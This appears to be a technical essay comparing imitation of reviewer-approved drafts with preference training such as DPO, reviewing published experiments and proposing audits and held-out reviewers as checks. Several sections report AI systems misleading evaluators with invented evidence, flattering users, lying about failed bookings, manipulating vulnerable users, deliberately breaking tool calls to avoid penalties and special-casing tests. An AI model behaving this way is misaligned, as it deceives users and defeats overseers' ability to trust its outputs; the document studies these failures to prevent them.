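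These results are surprising because the two objectives are mathematically equivalent. If $P$ is the probability of a right answer, one version of training maximises $P$ and the other minimises $1-P$, so with unlimited samples both would update the model in the same way. The same is true of human verdicts when the current model writes the drafts, because making approved drafts more likely has the same average effect as making rejected ones less likely.

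The difference must therefore come from limited samples and from the details of training. Suppose a model always solves a problem correctly and uses two methods equally often. Training that only makes wrong answers less likely doesn't change this model, because it gives none. Training that makes right answers more likely favors whichever method the model samples. With the oversized step from the earlier examples, one imitation update would take that method from 50% to 73%. The model is then more likely to sample the same method again, and may eventually stop using the other. This is probably part of why training on right answers reduced variety. Zhu and colleagues similarly point out that making one right answer more likely makes the alternatives less likely, including other right ones.

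Zhu and colleagues' experiment also tests whether filtered imitation can match reinforcement learning, because training repeatedly on right answers is close to repeated imitation. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on right answers alone improved performance quickly at first, but the gains then levelled off and the other methods overtook it. With Qwen3-4B, it failed. The best overall results came from using both right and wrong answers and giving the wrong ones more weight.

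### How much of RIFT's gain comes from rejections

RIFT, which gives wrong answers a small negative weight, can be compared more directly with imitation because both methods start from the same sampled answers. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 3,000 problems from MATH or 4,000 from another collection, NuminaMath. The table shows the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

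| Model and training problems | Before training | Imitation | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22.5% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 29.0% | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 29.5% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5% | 35.9% | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 42.9% |

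RIFT beat imitation in every row, by 11.4 points in the first and by 1.8 to 3.9 in the others. On the MATH problems, the gain was largest for the model that most often gave both right and wrong answers to the same problem. In the first row's setting, KTO, which also learns from a verdict on each output, reached 35.8%.

However, Liu and colleagues trained the imitation models with a learning rate five times as high as RIFT's, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with the wrong answers. This is more plausible because a small DeepSeek reasoning model's average accuracy fell from 43.0% to 37.9% when they trained it to imitate its own correct answers. In theory, this training can't lower accuracy on the training problems. A high learning rate could have caused the drop by making the model overfit, though testing on benchmarks instead of the training problems could also have contributed.

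The DPO column is a poor test of rejections too. Each pair contained one of the model's answers and the dataset's own solution. If the model's answer was right, it was preferred and the dataset's solution was rejected. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers on MATH were right 66% of the time, so about two thirds of its DPO pairs trained it to lower the probability of a correct solution. Even so, DPO beat imitation in three of the six rows.

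Liu and colleagues report an even larger gain of 19.1 points for RIFT over imitation in the share of problems solved within eight attempts. I'd ignore this figure because the imitation model's scores on all seven benchmarks are identical to a different model's single-attempt scores, which looks like a copying error.

I think RIFT's results support a modest benefit from training on wrong answers, perhaps a few points of accuracy. A comparison at the same learning rate would be much more convincing.

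### When the approved side matters more

Pan and colleagues tested the effects of approved and rejected responses separately. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on different combinations. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, with scores adjusted for length. The starting model scored 12.7.

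| What changed in the pairs | Open Assistant 2 data | UltraFeedback data |
|---|---|---|
| Approved response improved from low to best; rejected response always the worst | 15.2 → 20.9 | 25.8 → 36.5 |
| Rejected response worsened from high to worst; approved response always the best | 19.6 → 20.9 | 33.6 → 36.5 |

Improving the approved responses helped about four times as much as making the rejected ones worse. Part of that benefit comes from widening the gap between the two. But when Pan and colleagues widened the gap without changing the approved responses, scores rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

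Pan and colleagues also compared imitation of the best responses with a version of DPO whose rejected responses were fresh outputs from the current model. On UltraFeedback, imitation scored 35.8 and this version of DPO scored 37.6, so imitation alone achieved 93% of DPO's improvement over the starting model. They conclude that DPO in this setting is nearly the same as imitation.

This conclusion weakens the case for using rejections less than it seems to, because nobody had rejected those outputs. Lowering the log-probability of the current model's own outputs has no effect on average. Each output loses probability when the model samples it and gains probability when the model samples something else, and these changes cancel exactly. Lowering the probability of some outputs can be informative only if the outputs have been judged. Comparing two of the UltraFeedback experiments shows what happens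 when the rejected responses really are worse.

| Training on the same approved responses | AlpacaEval 2 | General knowledge | Following instructions | Truthfulness | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Imitation | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO against fresh, unjudged outputs | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO against the worst-ranked responses | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

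All three methods scored similarly on AlpacaEval 2, but DPO against the worst-ranked responses beat imitation by 3 to 5 points on tests of knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness. On the smaller Open Assistant dataset, the gains on those three tests were 0.8 to 2.4 points, and mathematics scores were slightly lower. A single conversational benchmark may therefore understate what rejected outputs contribute.

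Guo and colleagues tried to get the benefits of preference training without rejected outputs, using a method they call discriminative fine-tuning. They trained Mistral-7B on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback and discarded the dispreferred ones. For negative examples, they told the original model to be an unhelpful assistant and had it answer the same prompts. The method averaged 62.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.8 for imitation and 63.0 for the best method that used the real preference pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, it did worse than DPO, although its answers were shorter and AI judges tend to favour long ones.

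The choice of loss mattered more than the presence of negative examples. Guo and colleagues also trained models on the same generated outputs with other methods, and most of these did worse than imitation. SimPO, a relative of DPO, averaged 51.4, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 2.6%, compared with 45.3% for imitation. Guo and colleagues' own loss puts the most weight on whichever bad output the model is currently most likely to produce, which seems to make generated negatives safer to use.

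### Whether these results apply to a review gate

At a review gate, the current model writes the approved drafts. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, the approved responses came from existing datasets or other models, so, like demonstrations, they could include things the model would rarely write itself. Better approved responses helped a lot there, but a company can't get them just by approving more of the same drafts. It would need a stricter standard, a better source of drafts or employees who edit them.

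The generated negatives are also less suitable for a gate. Guo and colleagues could assume that the original model's outputs were worse than the preferred responses. In the blender example, reviewers would approve 46% of the model's ordinary drafts, and in the example with few rejections they would approve 95%. Treating all these drafts as bad would train the model against many replies the company is happy to send. Telling the model to be unhelpful would produce worse drafts, but not necessarily the mistakes it makes when it tries to help.

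The mathematics experiments resemble an approval gate in one way, because the models wrote both the right and the wrong answers. But their checks were consistent and easy to run, and the researchers could sample between eight and 100 answers to the same problem. A reviewer usually sees one draft and may reject it for reasons unrelated to its content. Rejections can also add more when the verdicts are human, because they help DPO distinguish excellent drafts from barely acceptable ones.

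Cost is a reason to use rejections from a gate, since the company has already paid for them. At 46% approval, every 100 approved drafts come with about 117 rejected ones. If the company ignored the rejected drafts, it could need up to 1.9 times as many reviews, or up to 21 times as many at 95.3% approval. The savings are smaller if the company uses only preference pairs, since most single drafts don't end up in one. Preference training also takes more tuning and often more memory. When approval is near 50%, it may be simpler to review more drafts and imitate the approved ones. Making up for rejections with extra approvals is much harder when rejections are rare.

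There is little direct evidence from review processes in actual use. Cursor trains on real programmers' acceptances and rejections, but it hasn't reported a comparison with training on acceptances alone. A company could run that comparison on its own records by training one copy of the model on approvals and another on both approvals and rejections. Reviewers would then judge new drafts without knowing which copy wrote them.

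The number of drafts needed to detect a difference between the two methods depends on the approval rate. In the blender example, imitation would ideally reach 63% approval and DPO with a beta of 1 would reach 80%. About 110 drafts from each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the example with few rejections, the ideal rates are 95.4% and 97.5%, so the company would need about 1,200 drafts from each copy.

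## What each method learns from reviewers' mistakes

Imitation and preference training both teach a model to write what reviewers approve. This works as long as reviewers approve good drafts more often than bad ones. But if a bad draft's fault is hard to see and reviewers like its style, they may approve it more often than a better draft.

### A flaw that reviewers miss

Suppose one reply to the blender message warmly and confidently promises the refund in two days, but the date is wrong. Another correctly explains that the date depends on the customer's bank. Reviewers approve the incorrect reply 95% of the time and the correct one 90% of the time.

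One round of imitation multiplies the flawed reply's probability, relative to the sound one's, by the ratio of their approval rates, 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. DPO uses approval odds instead, which are 19 for the flawed reply and 9 for the sound one. At its ideal optimum, DPO multiplies the relative probability by 19/9, or about 2.1, when beta is 1, and by (19/9)¹⁰, or about 1,760, when beta is 0.1.

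The table shows the ideal results for a model that starts out writing the flawed reply 5% of the time and the sound one 95% of the time.

| Training | Flawed replies | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90.3% |
| Imitation, one round | 5.3% | 90.3% |
| Imitation, ten rounds | 8.3% | 90.4% |
| DPO, beta = 1 | 10% | 90.5% |
| DPO, beta = 0.1 | 98.9% | 94.9% |

In the last row, nearly every draft is wrong, but a manager who looked only at the approval rate would think training had gone well.

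Real training stops well short of this. To reach a factor of 1,760, DPO has to raise the natural log of the ratio between the two replies' probabilities by about 7.5. A run that raises the log by half that amount multiplies the ratio by 42, and one that raises it by a tenth of that amount multiplies the ratio by 2.1. The data also favor the flawed reply only weakly, because it is the approved one in just 68% of the pairs that contain both.

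DPO amplifies correct judgments in the same way. If reviewers approved the sound reply 95% of the time and the flawed one 90%, the optimum would make the flawed reply 1,760 times rarer relative to the sound one. With DPO, then, the company has more to gain or lose from whether its reviewers rank drafts correctly.

Random carelessness, like that of the hurried reviewer described earlier, is less dangerous. It moves every draft's chance of approval closer to 100% but leaves the drafts' ranking unchanged, so both methods still favour the better drafts. Random mistakes also average out over many reviews, whereas more reviews only make the preference for a convincing flaw clearer.

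### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval has this effect on real people. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using stand-ins for human approval as the reward. For programs, the stand-in was passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

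New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
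| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than guessing, and they approved 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote harder-to-read code with fewer of the common errors people look for. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

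The short time limits probably made evaluators easier to mislead, though employees at a review gate are often in a hurry too. The experiment used only reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much less harm imitation would have done.

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

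The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI usually finds this signal useful, since a thumbs-down tends to mean that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them, and OpenAI's early assessment is that the combined changes in the update weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI hasn't reported a version trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

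OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because some of them relied on the same kind of judgment. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those results and the automated evaluations were good, though none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

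### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated repeated training on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its messages. In each round, they trained the model with KTO, treating the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as approved and the lowest-rated sixteenth as rejected.

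Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error they couldn't see. They gave low ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In another, users described problems such as gambling or drug use and rated encouragement highly, so the model learned to encourage them.

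The researchers then made only 2% of the users in this second setting respond well to encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It could use a short profile that described some users as gullible to tell the two groups apart, but an arbitrary cue such as the user's favourite colour also worked.

The group's small size gives little protection, because the ideal result of training depends on the verdicts for each kind of prompt separately. If a prompt reveals what its user will approve, the verdicts of the other 98% of users don't affect the ideal response to it. The selection rule could also have magnified the group's influence, because only 6.25% of conversations were approved. If the vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, their conversations could have made up almost a third of the approved ones.

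Early in the project, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the best conversations alone and got similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. This fits the calculation for the convincing flaw, in which imitation moves the model in the same direction as DPO, but in smaller steps.

The researchers acknowledge that these users were simulated and that some of the settings were unrealistic. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but that isn't an independent replication. They also point out that a model usually has no information about a paid reviewer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. At a review gate, however, the topic of a message may reveal who will review it. If a lenient employee handles every delivery question, the model can learn to give vague replies to those questions.

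### Discarded failures at Cursor

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, works by calling tools, which means sending structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor trains Composer on users' responses, extending the method it first used for Tab, and can release a new version every five hours. In March 2026 the company described two ways this training had gone wrong.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to produce broken tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

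Some invented rewards show why. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. If the chance of success is $p$, an attempt earns on average

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

An honest attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success gets an average reward of −0.4. A broken call gets 0 because the example is discarded, so training favours the broken call whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call gets −1, the same as a failed attempt, an honest attempt is always at least as good.

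Imitation alone wouldn't have created this incentive, because it gives discarded and rejected outputs the same weight of zero, and a broken call that nobody approves becomes rarer. The incentive arises when training penalises some failures and ignores others. A support company that trained a model on its rejected drafts as well as its approved ones would risk the same thing if its software dropped drafts too long to display, since the model could avoid rejection by writing very long replies to difficult customers.

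The second problem was that Composer could avoid being penalised for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never discouraged questions, however many it asked, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

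Imitation can go wrong in this second way. Reviewers might approve 97% of drafts that only ask for the customer's order number, because these contain nothing to object to, compared with 90% of complete replies. Such a draft brings customers who have already given their order number no closer to a refund. One round of imitation would make it 1.08 times as likely relative to a complete reply, and DPO with a beta of 1 would make it 3.6 times as likely.

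Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because they are trying to get something done and will object when the model cheats. This is plausible for a broken tool call, but less convincing for flattery, which GPT-4o's users rated highly.

### Whether it is safe to imitate only good examples

Reviewers approve some bad outputs, and a few may be enough for a model to learn bad behavior by imitation. *Countdown-Code* gave models a mathematical task in which they could either solve the problem or tamper with the test that checked their answer. Models could learn to tamper during supervised fine-tuning when only about 1% of the training examples contained tampering. In the blender example, 6.5% of the approved drafts are wrong, but ordinary mistakes may be harder to copy than a trick that always works.

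Even a perfect filter can fail. The clearest demonstration comes from ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with some tests, one of which expected the wrong answer. The only way to pass every test was to cheat by writing in a special case for the faulty one. They then followed three steps:

1. They had the model solve the problems under an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special cases. It cheated 28% of the time.
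2. They removed every solution that cheated, using a language model as the judge and then checking by hand. This left 146 honest solutions.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, but deleted the instruction from the prompts.

On new problems of the same kind, the resulting model cheated more than the original. Cheating fell when the researchers left the instruction in the prompts during fine-tuning.

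The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution. In half of these passages the model mentioned the tests, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests but then wrote a function without one. The judge approved the function, but fine-tuning also reinforced the thoughts about a workaround, in response to a prompt that no longer gave a reason for them.

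The formula for imitation can include this. If the model writes its drafts under an extra instruction $s$, and the developer deletes $s$ before training, the ideal result multiplies the probability of output $y$ by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \times \frac{a(x,y)}{A(x)}$$

where $A(x)$ is now the approval rate for drafts written under the instruction. The second factor is the reviewers' influence, as before. The first is the effect of the instruction, and it remains in everything that reviewers let through. With unlimited data, the second factor would still eliminate cheating, because the judge approves none of it. The increase must therefore come from how the model generalises from a small number of examples.

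The experiment is limited to one kind of task, and the researchers didn't test fine-tuning on the solutions without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible. The same examples reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, though by less than when the instruction stayed in. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* says that this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models cheat today.

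A company with a review gate should train on the same prompt that produced the draft. If the support company tells its model to discourage refunds, approves only the polite and accurate replies, and then trains without that instruction, the model may learn to discourage refunds even when it isn't told to. Reviewers who see only the final draft can't object to the reasoning behind it.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

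Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, passes a trait from one model to another through examples that appear unrelated to it. In the design described by Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers, so a reviewer would see nothing to reject in the remaining lists. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on those lists without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

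Researchers dispute how often this happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The add-on's rank determines how many independent directions of change it allows. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt as in its fine-tuning, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

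Feng and colleagues reply that each rank needs its own learning rate. After tuning it, they found that the effect weakened steadily from the lowest rank to the highest. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. More lists strengthened the effect, and with far more it appeared even without LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also produced it without LoRA, by altering the teacher's internal activity instead of giving it an instruction. So the effect doesn't seem to be only an artifact of LoRA. In any case, LoRA is a standard choice, so a company fine-tuning its own model might well use it.

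Preference training can transmit hidden traits too. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues scored the pairs in an existing preference dataset by how much a biased instruction would shift a model towards the preferred response. They kept the highest-scoring pairs and trained a student on them with DPO. The student acquired the bias when beta was high but not when it was low. A low beta instead amplifies the convincing flaw, so a company can't guard against both problems by changing beta in one direction.

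At a review gate, the model usually learns from its own drafts, so there is no separate teacher with a trait to pass on. The risk is greater when the drafts come from a version with different instructions or fine-tuning, especially if both versions were built on the same original model, because subliminal learning is strongest between such models. This could happen if the company switched to a new version and trained it on the old version's approved drafts.

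### Checks from outside the training records

A company can't find a flaw that wins reviewers' approval by analysing its review records more carefully. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this argument about training against an automatic checker. Suppose two companies have identical records, in which reviewers approve one reply 95% of the time and another 90% of the time. The reply approved more often is wrong at one company and excellent at the other. The drafts, verdicts and model updates are the same at both, so nothing computed from them can show which company has the wrong reply, and finding out requires information from another source.

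One source is an audit, in which someone with more time or better information rechecks a random sample of approved drafts. The auditor's extra information matters more than the second opinion. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, each problem came with an average of 34 tests, which caught errors that the evaluators' two or three tests missed. A support auditor could look up when the refund went out.

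If a flaw affects 5% of approved drafts, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it affects 1%, the same chance requires a sample of 299. Auditors who recognise the flaw only half the time need about twice as many drafts.

The results also depend on what the company does with the flawed drafts it finds. Suppose auditors recheck 10% of approved drafts and catch every flawed one among them. The table shows the factor by which each method then multiplies the ratio of the flawed reply's probability to the sound reply's.

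| Flawed drafts caught in the audit | Imitation, one round | DPO, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1.06 | 1,760 |
| Dropped from the data | 0.95 | 610 |
| Recorded as rejected | 0.95 | 0.015 |

The audit lowers the flawed reply's approval rate to 85.5%, below the sound reply's 90%, which is enough to reverse the effect of imitation. Dropping the flawed drafts barely helps DPO, because few rejections of that reply remain. Recording those drafts as rejected instead makes the flawed reply about 69 times rarer relative to the sound one. In this example, rechecking just over 5% of approved drafts would reverse the direction of training.

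That result depends on auditors who always recognise the flaw. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini screen every conversation, then tried both dropping the harmful ones and adding them to the rejected examples. Neither approach was clearly better. In the booking setting, screening stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, and the judge often missed this. An audit needs to look for new faults as well as known ones.

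Delayed outcomes are another source of information. A reviewer judges the promise of a refund before the customer finds out whether the money arrived. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Cursor measures how often Composer's edits remain in the user's code. In a comparison of versions, training on user responses raised this rate by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

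A delayed outcome can still mislead. If the company counts a case as resolved when the customer doesn't write back, a reply that talks the customer out of a valid claim is recorded as a success. A measure of whether the refund arrived on the promised date is harder to fake. Outcomes may also arrive after the model has been updated, so the data comes from an older version.

The company can also set aside some reviewers whose verdicts it never uses for training. If the model's approval rate rises with the regular reviewers but not with the held-out ones, the model has probably learned the regular reviewers' habits. This check won't reveal flaws that both groups miss. In Wen and colleagues' study, the training never used the evaluators' verdicts, but the trained models' outputs still misled them.

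Held-out reviewers are more useful if they work differently from the regular ones, for example by reading whole conversations or checking each claim against the company's policy. The expert testers who had doubts about GPT-4o had spent time talking to the model, while users who gave thumbs-up ratings were judging individual responses. OpenAI now says it will block a release over concerns like the testers' even when the results from users look good.

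## Which method suits which task

Raghavendra and colleagues tested how a developer should divide a fixed data budget between the two methods. They trained models on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering questions helpfully, following precise instructions and solving school-level maths problems. The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. They put all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of each budget into supervised fine-tuning, and the rest into preference pairs for DPO. They did more than 1,000 training runs, all on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

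Below about 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning alone did best. With more data, the best mix included a growing share of preference pairs, and the split could matter more than the total. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for fine-tuning did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for fine-tuning. KTO gave a similar pattern. The training settings may explain part of the result for small datasets, because DPO ran at a tenth of the learning rate used for fine-tuning, and 1,000 examples allowed only 125 updates.

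Preference training with no supervised stage worked poorly on maths. Before training, the model often answered a problem with a bare number instead of the numbered steps the researchers wanted. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, its answers were longer, but they rarely followed the format and accuracy hardly improved. On a question about the price of boots, it numbered its steps but kept repeating the same wrong one. Using under 10% of the budget for supervised fine-tuning before preference training raised maths scores by 15 to 20%.

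The supervised examples were summaries by Reddit users, the highest-rated responses in public datasets, and synthetic answers such as maths solutions by GPT-4o. Unlike drafts approved in review, they could show the model a format it didn't already use. A model whose drafts regularly pass review already writes in roughly the right format, so it probably doesn't need the supervised stage to learn it.

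The relative costs of supervised examples and preference pairs are also different at a gate. Raghavendra and colleagues counted one example the same as one pair in their main experiments, and when they priced their own synthetic maths data, a pair cost half as much as an example. At a gate where reviewers approve 80% of drafts, an approved draft takes an average of 1.25 reviews, while a pair made by reviewing two drafts of every message takes at least 6.25. The researchers concluded that supervised fine-tuning is worthwhile only with a small budget or when a supervised example is much cheaper than a preference judgement. At a gate, the supervised example usually is much cheaper.

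### Hospital tasks and code completion

The best method also depends on the task. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on several hospital tasks, with fewer than 5,000 training examples for each. DPO always started from the best fine-tuned model. Each table entry gives the score before training, after fine-tuning, and after DPO.

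| Task | Llama3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a urinary tract infection (F1) | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Deciding who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Deciding whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Medical exam questions (accuracy) | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (out of 5) | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |

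F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its findings that are right, and 1 is a perfect score. (The 0.52 for Mistral comes from the paper's abstract, while its results section gives 0.58.)

Fine-tuning was enough for the infection task, which has a strict rule that the passage must mention both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. DPO helped with most of the tasks that need judgement. Savage and colleagues suggest that models learn simple word associations from fine-tuning and more complex patterns from the contrast between good and bad answers.

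That explanation seems unlikely for the patient messages. Each message had only two possible labels, so the rejected label added no information to the correct one. The gain probably came from how DPO trains, or just from having a second stage of training. Nobody tested a second stage of fine-tuning, though the researchers had already chosen the number of training steps by finding where the validation error levelled off. DPO also took two to four times as much computing time.

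DPO did far worse than fine-tuning in a study of code completion by Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*. They wanted to stop small models from using functions and variables that don't exist in a project. They took about 100,000 gaps in real code and used the developer's own code as the approved completion for each. Larger models wrote the rejected completions, usually by changing a name or adding a false argument. The table shows how often the trained models reproduced the developer's code exactly on a benchmark of such errors.

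| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 42.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the developers' code | 58.7% | 61.7% |
| DPO on the pairs | 13.3% | 24.2% |
| ORPO on the pairs | 59.7% | 62.4% |

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss and needs no reference model. It did about as well as fine-tuning alone, so the rejected completions added little here.

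Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse to completions that run past the end of the gap. That can't fully explain it, because cutting the 7-billion-parameter model's output to the correct number of lines only raised its score from 24.2% to 25.8%. The two outputs in each pair were nearly identical, and the model being trained had written neither. Both conditions favour likelihood displacement. Fine-tuning on 5,000 or 20,000 examples also hurt the larger model, which scored 18.7% and 26.9% respectively, well below its score before training.

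### Teaching a format and removing a fault

When a model never produces the required format, fine-tuning on examples of it is the natural choice, because a preference loss only changes relative probabilities. If the support company wants every reply to start with a case number and the model never writes one, employees need to write or edit some replies first. A few hundred to a thousand might be enough, since 1,000 worked answers taught the model most of the maths format.

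A fine-tuned model copies whatever its examples have in common, including things nobody meant to teach. Most completions in the code experiment were one line long, so the 3-billion-parameter model learned to write short ones. Its accuracy on multi-line gaps fell from 27.1% to 11.0%.

Rejections are more useful when the drafts are generally good but share one fault. Suppose the model has to state the refund policy, gets it wrong 5% of the time, and reviewers catch every mistake. At the point where the model chooses between the right and the wrong policy, imitating an approved draft raises the right one's logit by 0.05 times the step size. Penalising a rejected draft lowers the wrong one's logit by 0.95 times the step size, 19 times as much. Approvals are also 19 times as common, so the two groups have the same total effect. But if the company can check or label only a few hundred records,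 the model will learn more from rejections.

The ideal pair is a reply with the wrong policy and the same reply with the policy corrected. Training on such pairs is also the most likely to fail as DPO did in the code experiment, so the company should use a loss with an imitation term and watch whether the approved replies lose probability. Before training, it should try simpler fixes, such as putting the current refund policy in the prompt, which may be enough to remove the fault.

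### Many acceptable answers

Some tasks have many good answers, and models trained with DPO tend to produce only a few of them. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this with agents that navigate a simple grid world, solve puzzles by changing the rules, or shop online. After a small Qwen model had been fine-tuned on successful runs, DPO raised its average success rate from 66% to 68% but reduced the number of different successful routes it found per attempt from 0.36 to 0.31.

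On the two game benchmarks, models trained to imitate only successes found more varied routes than models trained with DPO, but succeeded much less often. They found 0.44 to 0.47 different routes per attempt and succeeded 64% to 72% of the time, while DPO averaged 0.41 routes and 89% success. Variety alone is therefore a weak reason to train without rejected outputs.

Ko and colleagues propose a loss that also uses pairs of two successful outputs. For those pairs, training doesn't pick a winner. It aims for a fixed ratio between the two, based on how often the reference model used each:

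$$q(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

If the reference model uses two good options in the ratio 80 to 20, an $\alpha$ of 1 keeps that ratio, an $\alpha$ of 0 makes the options equally likely, and the default of 0.5 gives 67 to 33. The method treats pairs of a success and a failure as DPO does. It raised the average success rate to 76% and the number of routes per attempt to 0.40. When the researchers changed one action in a successful grid-world run, the agents recovered 75% of the time, compared with 70% after DPO.

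A review gate can supply pairs like this whenever reviewers approve two drafts for the same message. A company that doesn't want to write a new loss could instead sample more randomly from its DPO model. That raised DPO to 0.39 routes per attempt and lowered success by only one point, although in fiction more random sampling has produced strings that weren't words.

### Very high and very low approval

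The case for using rejections is strongest when reviewers approve nearly everything and the main thing left to improve is consistency. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models for formal reasoning that software can check, compared fine-tuning with DPO on the same problems. Both versions of its 4-billion-parameter model solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO version solved another 25, and only the fine-tuned version solved another eight, so DPO's main benefit was solving the same problems more reliably.

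Mistaken rejections are also a bigger danger here, but a second reviewer could check for them quickly. At 95% approval, 10,000 drafts produce 500 rejections, which would take about a day to read at one minute each.

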